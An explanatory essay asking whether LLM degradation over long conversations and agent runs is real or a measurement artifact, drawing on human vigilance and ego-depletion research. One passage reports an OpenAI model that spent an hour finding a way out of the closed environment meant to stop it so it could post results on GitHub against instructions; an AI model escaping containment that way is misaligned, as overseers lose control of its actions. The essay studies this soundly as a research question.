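# Is degradation over long interactions a real phenomenon or a measurement artifact?

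## What is claimed, and what changes in a long interaction

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also run agents, which work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Users, researchers and the companies that build these models often report that the models become less accurate, less faithful to the goal they were given at the start, or less safe as a conversation or an agent run gets longer. This is usually called degradation, which in its neutral sense means only that measured performance falls as the interaction grows. The interaction itself might cause the fall, but so might something else that grows alongside it, or the way the results were scored.

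OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August 2025, after cases of people turning to ChatGPT in acute crises. The statement acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates for either long or short conversations, so we can't tell from the statement how large the problem is.

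A newer claim concerns agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had found its models "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run), and when it trained the model to remember better, the model stayed aligned for longer. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, makes the more general claim that accuracy and recall degrade as the amount of text grows, an effect called "context rot". In the standing instructions for two of its 2025 models, Anthropic also wrote that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations".

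Most academic measurements find degradation over long interactions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports an average performance drop of 39% from single-turn to multi-turn tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found some drift from the assigned goal in every agent they tested, though the best one kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

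### How a model reads a conversation

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what text comes next. Training sets the weights, and they do not change during an ordinary conversation. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word.

When a user sends a first message, the software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. This first context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's message. The model writes its reply one token at a time, and then the computation ends. When the user sends a second message, the software assembles a new context from the system prompt, the first message, the first reply and the second message. Each turn, meaning one message and its reply, repeats this procedure on a longer text.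 If every message is 100 tokens long and every reply is 300, the model reads 100 tokens at turn 1, 500 at turn 2 and 19,700 at turn 50, not counting the system prompt.

In symbols, the reply at turn *t* is a draw from a probability distribution P(reply | *x*ₜ; θ), where *x*ₜ is the context at that turn and θ stands for the weights. The turn number appears only as a label on the text. Two identical contexts therefore give the same distribution of replies, whether one of them took three hours to build up or somebody pasted it in a second ago. (Single replies can still differ, because the model samples.)

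Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a stateless interface, in which the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. The earlier replies in that history don't have to come from Claude. A developer can write them by hand, and Claude will continue the conversation from there. Some services store the history between requests or cache the processing of it, which saves money and traffic but doesn't change the text in the context.

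A long conversation therefore does not use up anything in the model. It does fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in, which is up to a million tokens for current Claude models, but a new conversation starts with an empty window. OpenAI's explanation in its August 2025 statement was that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. This cannot literally happen, because the results of training are stored in the weights, which do not change during a conversation. But the training can have less influence on the reply when the model is responding to a long and unusual text.

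### Where the surrounding system changes

A chatbot is a model plus a good deal of other software, and that software can change what happens partway through.

Chat interfaces such as claude.ai can shorten the history by dropping the oldest messages first. With the tools in Anthropic's *Context editing*, a developer can clear old tool results and old reasoning before the text reaches the model. The method in Anthropic's *Compaction* replaces earlier history with a summary. Once the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens, Claude writes the summary, and on later requests the system drops everything that came before it. If the summary leaves out an instruction from turn 2, the model will break that instruction from then on. A user would call this forgetting, but it happens because the instruction is no longer in the model's input.

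In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced those symptoms to a change made on 26 March. The company had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problem in internal use or in its tests. The model itself had not changed, though to users it appeared to get worse during a session.

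Software can also add text. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists, as of April 2026, a "long conversation reminder" that the company may attach to the end of a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, get a notice of their remaining tokens after each tool call. Memory features carry text from one conversation into another, so a new conversation may not start empty. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 list memory as on by default for individual plans, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety summaries that can carry over from a user's earlier chat to a later one.

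Finally, the model itself may change. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon move some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A later OpenAI safety overview (2025) reports that the company had been doing this, but would now send such conversations to GPT-5 Instant for quicker replies if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's August statement was about these same conversations, so anyone who compares early and late replies in them may be comparing two models. Claude users can switch models themselves mid-conversation, as Anthropic notes in the instructions for Claude Fable 5.

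Only switching models brings in different weights, while the other interventions change the text the model reads. Any change in a single model's behaviour must therefore come through that text, but a researcher testing a consumer app may not know what the text was.

### Four readings of a decline

"It degrades with length" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

People commonly take degradation to mean that the model wears out with use, so that it does badly at turn 50 because it has already done 49 turns of work. Researchers can test this by pasting the text of a long live session into a new request, asking the next question many times, and comparing the answers with those from the live session. If the live session gives worse answers to identical text, something has worn out. But when the weights are fixed and the interface is stateless, such a result should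 prompt a search for a software fault.

Some behaviour does look like fatigue. In a post on long-running coding agents, an engineer at Anthropic described "context anxiety", in which some models wrap up their work too early as they near what they think is their context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this behaviour strongly. Summarising the history did not reliably prevent it, but starting a fresh context with a written handover did, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing it. The success of a fresh context proves little by itself, because it would help a tired model too. But unlike ordinary rest, this fix consists entirely of replacing the text and takes no time. Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two models that receive running notices of their remaining tokens. These notices may be the cause, though that is only a suspicion.

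Another possibility is that length itself does harm, whatever the text is about, perhaps because the relevant part gets harder to pick out. The evidence would be a fall in performance when an experimenter adds irrelevant material to the context but keeps the question and the needed facts the same. However, length can mean the number of tokens, the number of turns, or the distance between an instruction and the moment the model has to obey it. A user who pastes in a long contract adds many tokens in one turn, while fifty one-line exchanges add many turns but few tokens, and either can increase that distance. Anthropic's claim about context rot concerns tokens, and OpenAI's hotline example concerns messages over a long period, so the two effects could easily have different causes.

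If degradation depends on content rather than length, a history will do harm when it contains an early mistake that the model keeps building on, a user who keeps pushing, or an instruction that contradicts an earlier one, while a history of the same length without these will do no harm. Replaying a recorded conversation with one part changed and the rest kept would test this.

An incident OpenAI reported with its long-running model shows how hard it is to tell whether a failure comes from an interaction's length or its content. The company had told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging tool, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for them to be submitted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of the closed environment meant to stop it, then followed the benchmark's instructions. It may have lost track of the company's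 instruction during the long run, but it could just as well have chosen wrongly between two conflicting instructions, which might happen at turn 1. Rerunning the task without the benchmark's request, or with the conflict at the start, would help show which explanation is right.

The last possibility is a measurement artifact, where the curve falls although the model does equally well at every turn. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake on each turn. The chance of a run without any mistake is then 0.98ⁿ after *n* turns, or 36% after 50 turns and 13% after 100, so a chart of clean runs against length would fall steeply. OpenAI made a related point about its own model when it wrote that persistence gives such systems more opportunities for unwanted actions. A flat hazard would be evidence for this reading, meaning that among runs that have not yet failed, the chance of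 a first failure stays the same from turn to turn. The failures would still be real, since somebody who needs 100 clean turns would have an 87% chance of at least one serious mistake, but it would be wrong to tell them that the model got worse.

Degradation caused by a conversation's content, rather than its length, still seems to count as real. If a model makes an early error that worsens its later answers, the interaction has caused the decline by any ordinary standard, and the user suffers from it. Some would object that length is being blamed for something else, since the same model does fine when given a better history, but that seems too strict. The case is different when the content only happens to accompany length. People with hard problems have longer conversations, so a log of their chats will show worse answers at later turns even if the history itself has no effect.

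In an intermediate case, the conversation's history changes what a good answer is. OpenAI points out that a request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something different after earlier signs of distress. If a model gives its usual answer to such a request at turn 40, it has failed a harder test than the one it passed at turn 1. When OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect such signals, safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. This is consistent with an effect of the conversation's content, but better recall of distant text could also have produced the gain.

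An effect of content counts as real when changing the history changes how well the model does, with the final question and the standard for a good answer held fixed. Such an effect doesn't establish a general rule about length, because a different conversation of the same length might do no harm, or might help.

### The shape of the curve

A model that scores 90% at turn 1 and 65% at turn 50 could have declined in several ways. It may have dropped to 65% at turn 2 and stayed there. It may have lost about half a percentage point every turn. Or it may have fallen quickly to 75% by turn 10, reached 65% by turn 25 and levelled off. Testing only turns 1 and 50 would not show which of these happened. At turn 150, the model would still score 65% if it had dropped once or levelled off, but about 15% if it had kept declining steadily.

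The shape of the decline is also a clue to its cause. A step suggests something that happened once, such as the task arriving in pieces or the software replacing the history with a summary. A slope suggests something that builds up with every turn, such as tokens, instructions or mistakes. A fall that levels off suggests that the process has a limit, or that the conversations most likely to fail did so early and only the more robust ones remain.

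The shape of an average curve is only a clue to the cause. Suppose performance drops sharply in every conversation at compaction, which happens at 150,000 tokens. Some conversations reach that length at turn 20 and others at turn 200, so the average declines gradually even though no single conversation does. In the 2% example, the curve of clean runs falls fast and then flattens even though the model does not change. Identifying a cause therefore requires the individual trajectories (the full records of each conversation or run) as well as the mean.

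### What human fatigue research can lend

Decades of psychological research on human fatigue can supply hypotheses about models and methods for testing them, but it cannot supply the mechanism, since a model has no body to tire and its weights do not change. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, took a hypothesis from this research. Human observers miss more signals when signals are rare and they have been watching for a long time, so Mao hypothesized that as a tool's failures became rarer, a model would explain them at greater length and then, past some point, barely explain them at all. In three small models, explanations did get longer as failures became rarer when the models had to explain each failure immediately, but their length then leveled off instead of collapsing. Mao did not claim a shared cause, and wrote that human vigilance has "no obvious analogue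 in a stateless next-token predictor".

The methods used to study decline in human performance may transfer to language models better than the hypotheses do. Researchers who study long watches have had to work out whether an observer can no longer see the signal or has only become slower to report it. Researchers who study self-control have had to ask whether a well-known decline would hold up in a large replication. Both questions also apply to a model at turn 50.

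## The vigilance decrement: lost ability or a changed threshold

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. Despite good training and obvious reasons to concentrate, they missed more blips the longer a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and the experiments he published in 1948 began the laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Psychologists call the fall in detections during a watch the vigilance decrement. Hundreds of experiments have reproduced it, but researchers still disagree about whether observers become less able to tell a signal from everything else or only less ready to report one.

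### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a kind of clock. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one equal step every second. Observers had to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes, so only 1% of the movements were signals. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour rest.

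*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that detections fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. The people who rested recovered fully. Others received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply without rest. But it made no difference to tell people in advance that more signals would come while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone.

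This steep early fall appears in group averages, but individual observers rarely follow the same smooth curve, according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. They also discuss an objection from the psychologist Peter Hancock, who argues that experimenters create the decrement by imposing an artificial watch on people. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and military observers show similar declines in realistic settings. The decrement doesn't appear in every long watch, though. In a study they cite of people reading mammograms, the ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall with time.

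### Two ways to miss more signals

Counting detections can't show why they fell, so vigilance researchers use signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains in a short primer. In this theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Signals give more evidence on average, but the amount varies for both signals and ordinary events, so a weak signal can look like an ordinary event. The observer says "signal" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off.

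A hit is a "signal" response to a real signal, and a false alarm is the same response to an ordinary event. If H is the proportion of signals that the observer reports and F is the proportion of ordinary events that the observer wrongly reports, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average signal and the average ordinary event, so a larger value means the observer can tell them apart better. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. An observer with a positive c is conservative and wants more evidence before responding.

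Suppose that an observer starts a watch with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, and that hits later fall to 75%. Here are two ways it could have happened:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, if the observer is stricter | 75% | 3% | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| Later, if the observer is less able | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

A chart of detections would look the same in both cases. But the stricter observer has lost no ability and could return to 90% hits by going back to the old cut-off, with 10% false alarms again. An observer with a d′ of 1.35 could reach 90% hits only with false alarms on 47% of ordinary events.

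### When there are almost no false alarms

This method depends on false alarms, and most vigilance tasks produce very few. Suppose an observer starts with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the hit rate later falls to 75%. If only the cut-off moves, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.01%. If the signals become harder to detect while the observer demands the same evidence, it stays at 0.1%. In a block with 200 ordinary events, the expected number of false alarms is 0.02 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Most blocks will contain none either way, so the researcher can't tell the two cases apart.

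Because z(0) is minus infinity, researchers have to adjust a false-alarm count of zero before calculating d′, and the result may be wrong. A common correction adds half a false alarm to the count and one event to the total, which here gives a rate of 0.25%. If the hit rate falls from 90% to 75% while false alarms stay at zero, d′ appears to fall from 4.09 to 3.48, even if the observer only became stricter. This floor effect occurs because false alarms can't drop below zero, so a change in the cut-off shows up partly as a loss of sensitivity.

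Many studies used a different index, A′, which seemed to avoid some of the assumptions behind d′. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes simulations in which A′ fell whenever the cut-off moved away from neutral, even though the simulated observer's true sensitivity never changed. Another index, Az, changed much less in the same simulations. But no index can show a difference between two observers who both made no false alarms.

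### The dispute over sensitivity

Researchers disagreed as soon as they applied signal detection theory to vigilance. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more conservative during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ itself fell. One difference was that Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less.

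Parasuraman and Davies offered a way to reconcile such results in 1977. They sorted the published tasks by type and found that sensitivity fell only when events came at most 2.5 seconds apart and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory load and event rate control sensitivity decrements in sustained attention*, tested this with sounds. In one task, people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which didn't require remembering earlier sounds. In the other, they listened for a tone slightly louder than the rest, which required remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations, as they would if people became more conservative, but d′ fell only when the memory task ran at the fast rate.

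See and colleagues (1995) complicated this rule with a larger review. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, found a substantial average loss of sensitivity (effect size 0.71), and concluded that such losses were much more common than people had believed. But in the figures that Klein and Feltmate reproduce, the largest average loss, 0.91, came from slow sensory tasks with no memory comparison, where the 1977 rule predicted none. That average is based on only seven conditions, so it may not mean much, but it could also be a sign that the usual measures were picking up something other than sensitivity.

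Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued for that second explanation, and called the sensitivity measures in modern vigilance tasks "inappropriate and largely uninterpretable". Their main reason was the floor effect. To demonstrate it, they showed people a series of words and asked them to respond only to four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were ordinary objects, which hardly anyone would mistake for an animal. For a second group, some of the other words were lures (animals without four legs), which appeared as often as the targets. When they counted all responses in the usual way, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared only targets with lures, where false alarms were common enough to measure, people had become more conservative and sensitivity had not fallen.

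Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) published a rebuttal, *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. They pointed out that a task with targets, lures and objects has three kinds of event, while the standard theory assumes two. Participants had also done the task online, for only 12 minutes, in uncontrolled conditions. If false-alarm rates near zero distort d′, they also distort measures of the criterion, so the floor effect can't prove that the criterion is what changed.

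The point about the criterion is correct. In the example with 200 ordinary events, the true change in c is 0.61, but the corrected formula gives 0.30. The cause of many older results is therefore unknown, which weakens claims of a sensitivity loss as much as claims of a criterion shift. The objection about three kinds of event seems weaker, because people gave only one response, "four-legged animal", and a single cut-off could have produced all their answers. However, Thomson, Besner and Smilek measured how well people told targets from lures, and that ability might hold steady while some other discrimination gets worse.

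The worry about online testing has mostly gone away, partly because of work by two of the critics, Hancock and Szalma. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), they gave the word task to 130 people in a laboratory and replicated the original results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures.

### Lapses

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the observer attends to every event. If an observer daydreams and responds to nothing, hits and false alarms both fall. If the observer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms stops attending to a fifth of events, the rates become 72% and 8%, which give a d′ of 1.99 and a c of 0.41. The observer performs the same as before on the events they attend to, so these values wrongly indicate a loss of ability and a more conservative threshold.

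Hits and false alarms are only two numbers, so they can't separate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain how to separate them by varying the strength of the stimulus from very weak to very strong and plotting how often people say "signal" at each strength. The plot is usually an S-shaped curve. If people become more conservative, the whole curve shifts sideways, and if they lose sensitivity, it becomes less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive observer misses even the most obvious signals. Guesses affect both ends, because someone who isn't looking may still sometimes say "signal".

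McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method to compare the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults. They found a more conservative criterion, more lapses and a real loss of sensitivity, which seemed to show that each side had been partly right.

Later work has not supported the loss of sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, ran a preregistered replication and attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and to lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a much larger experiment than McCarley and Yamani's, with 356 participants. They saw pairs of small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute, and reported when the gap between the marks was larger than a set value. The researchers chose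 these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The speed fits the 1977 rule, and participants apparently also had to remember that value. The analysis gave decisive evidence for a more conservative criterion, more lapses and fewer positive guesses, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity.

The same researchers reanalysed data from an earlier study, probably McCarley and Yamani's, that had reported a loss of ability. They traced the reported loss to a misspecified model, one whose assumptions did not fit how people produced their answers. The problem may have been that the 2021 paper's three mechanisms did not include a change in guessing.

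The reviews from 2025 are more cautious than this result might suggest. Klein and Feltmate accept that the floor effect and lapses can both create a false loss of sensitivity. But they think it is unwarranted to rule out real losses in every vigilance task, and they want researchers to repeat the older comparisons between tasks with better methods. Hemmerich and colleagues note that studies using these curves after 2021 found robust changes only in the criterion and lapses. Many recent experiments last minutes, while Mackworth's longest watch lasted two hours, and Shalev considers it open whether declines over minutes and declines within an hour are the same phenomenon. A loss of sensitivity could still appear in a long watch, but a fall in detections is not enough to show one, and the best recent evidence points to a stricter threshold and more frequent lapses.

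### Why a threshold would move

Becoming more conservative can be a sensible thing to do. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the standard formula for the best cut-off. It uses β, which says how many times more likely the evidence must be under a signal than under an ordinary event before the observer should respond:

β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] / [V(H) + C(M)]

P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities of an ordinary event and of a signal. The other terms are the value of a correct rejection (staying silent when there is no signal), the cost of a false alarm, the value of a hit and the cost of a miss. If these values and costs are all equal, only the probabilities matter. The best β is then 1 when half of all events are signals, and 99 at the 1% rate of Mackworth's clock.

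The effect on detections is dramatic. Suppose that somebody practises with equal numbers of signals and ordinary events, settles at 90% hits and 10% false alarms, and then begins a watch with 1% signals. In 1,000 events this person will make about 99 false alarms and miss one signal. With the same sensitivity and the new best cut-off, the person would catch only 30% of the signals, but would make about one false alarm and miss seven. Total errors fall from 100 to eight while detections collapse. (For a submarine patrol, a miss costs far more than a false alarm, so the best cut-off would be much lower.)

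Something like this does seem to happen. Klein and Feltmate report that Craig reviewed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for the idea that people first overestimate how common signals are, then respond less often to match the true rate. Fraulini and colleagues reply that Craig considered this a byproduct of poor training. That is a fair point about vigilance in general, but it means the practice session can cause part of a measured decline. Gawron also describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which a cautious observer reports fewer signals, concludes from this that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes even more cautious.

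### Empty reserves or wandering attention

None of this explains why attention lapses more often. According to resource depletion theory, sustained watching uses up a limited mental supply faster than the observer can replace it. Fraulini and colleagues defend this theory with evidence that blood flow to the brain slows during a watch, and slows more in tasks that require a comparison with memory. But blood flow might also slow because people stop trying as hard, so the slowing doesn't show that a resource ran out. The "resource" is also hard to define. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls depletion theory the most popular account, but "qualitative and vague" at best.

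In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a rival theory, called resource control theory. On this view, the supply of attention stays constant, but control over where it goes weakens. The mind tends to wander by default, so as control weakens, more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. This fits the finding that people often do better when a task is more varied or engaging, which a simple depletion theory would not predict. However, Hemmerich and colleagues point out that the theory has been tested little and explains only in abstract terms why control should weaken. One possible answer is that people weigh the benefit of carrying on against whatever else they could be doing, and during a dull watch the alternatives gradually come to seem more worthwhile.

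A rest break can help separate these explanations, depending on how it is set up. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely. If the signals after the break were as hard as those before it, harder signals did not cause the earlier decline. The recovery also counts against learning as the whole explanation, because someone who has learned that signals are rare should still know it half an hour later. But it doesn't distinguish depletion from control, because rest would both restore a depleted resource and relieve boredom.

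Shorter breaks are more informative. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which an interruption after 40 minutes made people respond faster, and a longer interruption helped more, as depletion theory would predict. In another, interruptions of only 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Mackworth's telephone message is harder still to explain by depletion, because a supply that took an hour to run down should not refill during a phone call. The theory could survive if the brain holds an energy reserve that it releases only when the task seems worth it. But a depleted person with a reserve would behave much like someone who had stopped bothering, which makes the theories difficult to tell apart. A better experiment would keep the length of the break fixed and vary what people do during it. If half an hour of a different demanding task restored performance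 as well as half an hour of rest, the decline could hardly be due to a general supply running out.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a break is a fresh session.

### Methods that carry over

The methods don't depend on either theory. Suppose an agent reviews hundreds of code changes in one long run and catches fewer security flaws near the end. To find out whether it has become worse at recognising flaws, a researcher also needs to know how often it flags clean code. If false flags have fallen too, the agent may only have become more reluctant to flag anything. Similarly, a model that refuses fewer harmful requests late in a long conversation may also be refusing fewer harmless ones.

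The items must be hard enough to produce both misses and false alarms. For human studies, Swets and Kristofferson recommended in 1970 a d′ between 1 and 2 and a false alarm rate above about 2%. At 2%, a set of 200 clean items gives only four false alarms on average, which is too few for a precise comparison. Model researchers can collect more data because they can run the same point in an interaction hundreds of times, while a person can sit through a given watch only once.

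Early and late items also have to be equivalent. The simplest way to ensure this is to assign items to positions at random and keep the share of signals constant. If flaws are common at the start of a run and rare at the end, an agent that adjusts to the change will flag less, and may be right to. If half of the examples in the instructions contain flaws, they might create the same false expectation as a practice session with too many signals.

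Lapses need a separate measure. Giesbrecht points out in a conference abstract that when people respond only to targets, a failure to respond looks the same as a decision that no target was there. A model should therefore have to give an explicit yes or no for every item, so that an empty reply, or an answer to an earlier question, doesn't count as a "no". Including some very easy items also helps. If a model that normally gets these right begins to fail them, something other than a gradual loss of discrimination has probably gone wrong, though the cause needn't resemble human daydreaming.

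A flat performance curve needs as much scrutiny as a falling one, because it can hide opposing changes. Gyles and colleagues had 180 people judge for 12 minutes whether sets of numbers indicated an attack on a computer network. Between the first and last four minutes, the hit and false alarm rates each changed by about one percentage point. In the fitted model, however, lapses rose from 5% to 7% of trials, and the share of lapses in which people guessed that there was an attack fell from 70% to 56%. People also became more precise at estimating the numbers, which partly offset the effect of the lapses on their hit rate.

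## Ego depletion: a decline that large replications did not find

One of the psychologist Roy Baumeister's best-known ideas is that self-control runs on some kind of energy and fails when the energy runs low. In a recent essay, *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls that the idea came partly from research on vigilance. Early in his career he read that navy personnel could not keep their attention on a sonar screen indefinitely, even when missing a submarine might get them killed. He also read that people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both.

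This became the theory of ego depletion, which holds that all acts of self-control, from resisting a biscuit to hiding an emotion, draw on one limited supply. Somebody who has just used self-control should therefore be worse at the next task that requires it, even if the tasks are otherwise unrelated. That is a bolder claim than the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at the task they are already doing. The theory was extremely popular. According to *Is ego depletion real*, a review of the debate, even Barack Obama said he had changed his behaviour because of it.

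### Radishes and unsolvable puzzles

Nearly all the laboratory evidence comes from one design. Experimenters randomly divide people into two groups. One group does a task that demands self-control, while the other does an easier version. Both groups then do the same second task, which also needs self-control but is otherwise unrelated. If the first group does worse on it, the difference is the depletion effect. Researchers usually report it as Cohen's d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among people in the same group). Cohen's d is different from the d′ of signal detection theory.

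Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice published the first experiments in *Ego depletion* (1998). In the most famous one, which Baumeister later described in The Psychologist, hungry people sat in front of freshly baked cookies, sweets and a bowl of radishes. The experimenters told one group to eat only the radishes and left them alone for five minutes. They told a second group to eat the sweets, and a third group skipped the food. All three groups then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after 8.35 minutes on average, while the other two groups lasted more than twice as long. In another experiment from the same paper, people who had suppressed their emotions did worse at solving anagrams afterwards.

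### How 198 tests could mislead

In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 83 studies in a meta-analysis, *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control*. Across 198 separate tests, they found an average effect size of d = 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.67, as reported in *Ego Depletion in Real-Time*). If the true effect were that large, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the comparison group about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

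The narrow interval allows only for chance differences among the experiments in the collection, not for experiments that nobody published. The table of studies behind the meta-analysis, *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, lists the radish experiment with 44 people and a d of 1.79. With 22 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the observed d is at least about 0.61. If the true d were 0.1, roughly one such experiment in twenty would reach significance in the predicted direction, and each of those would show an effect at least six times the true size. If journals published only these, a meta-analysis of them would find a large and very consistent effect.

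Evan Carter and Michael McCullough looked for signs of this in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*. They estimated that the average experiment in the collection had about a 55% chance of detecting the effect, so around 89 of the 198 tests should have missed it, but only 47 did. They also used regression to compare effects across experiments of different sizes. Results vary more among small experiments than among big ones, but the average effect should be the same unless null results are missing, in which case the small experiments that remain show larger effects. Extending the regression line to an imaginary experiment so large that it has no sampling error gives a corrected estimate, which Carter and McCullough concluded was not meaningfully different from zero.

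Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014), in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”*, objected to dismissing the effect on these grounds. A weakness of the regression method is that small experiments might legitimately find larger effects, for example because their first task was more demanding. In 2015 Carter and other colleagues ran a new meta-analysis that included unpublished experiments. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, they found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test, and no effect distinguishable from zero for any other kind of task.

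Baumeister replies that if the hundreds of positive findings were luck, there should be just as many showing that people do better when depleted, and there are close to none. But this argument assumes that researchers publish every result. An experimenter who expects depletion and finds the opposite may well decide that something went wrong and not publish the result. Researchers can check whether the effect is real by having many laboratories agree to report whatever they find.

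### Three tests with thousands of participants

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reports such a test from 23 laboratories. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed the procedure and the analysis in advance. Participants looked for the letter "e" in words, with or without complicated rules about when to respond, and then did a second task that required them to ignore misleading information. All but one of the laboratories had predicted an effect. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) notes that only three laboratories found an effect distinguishable from zero, and in one of those the participants given the complicated rules did better on the second task.

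Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to address the complaint that the 2016 tasks were unusual. They asked experts on depletion to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories rated the proposals. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every "e" on a page, then half of the people got a new page with harder rules. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures, some of which were impossible to trace. In the other 16, people wrote a story about a trip, and half had to avoid any word containing an A or an N. Everyone then answered questions such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

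The third test, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* by Dang, Barker and colleagues, also appeared in 2021. Participants first named the colour in which words were printed. For the depleted group, most of the words spelled a different colour. Participants then had to resist looking at a flash on one side of a screen to catch a letter on the other. Dang had earlier found an effect of 0.48 with these tasks.

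| | Laboratories | Participants | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 |

The three estimates are close together and their intervals overlap almost entirely, though people often describe the results as two failures and one success. The average weighted by precision is about 0.07, with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.12. This figure is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that "no effect" may be slightly too strong. An effect of that size would still be about a ninth of the 2010 estimate, and a depleted person would do worse than a comparison person 52% of the time.

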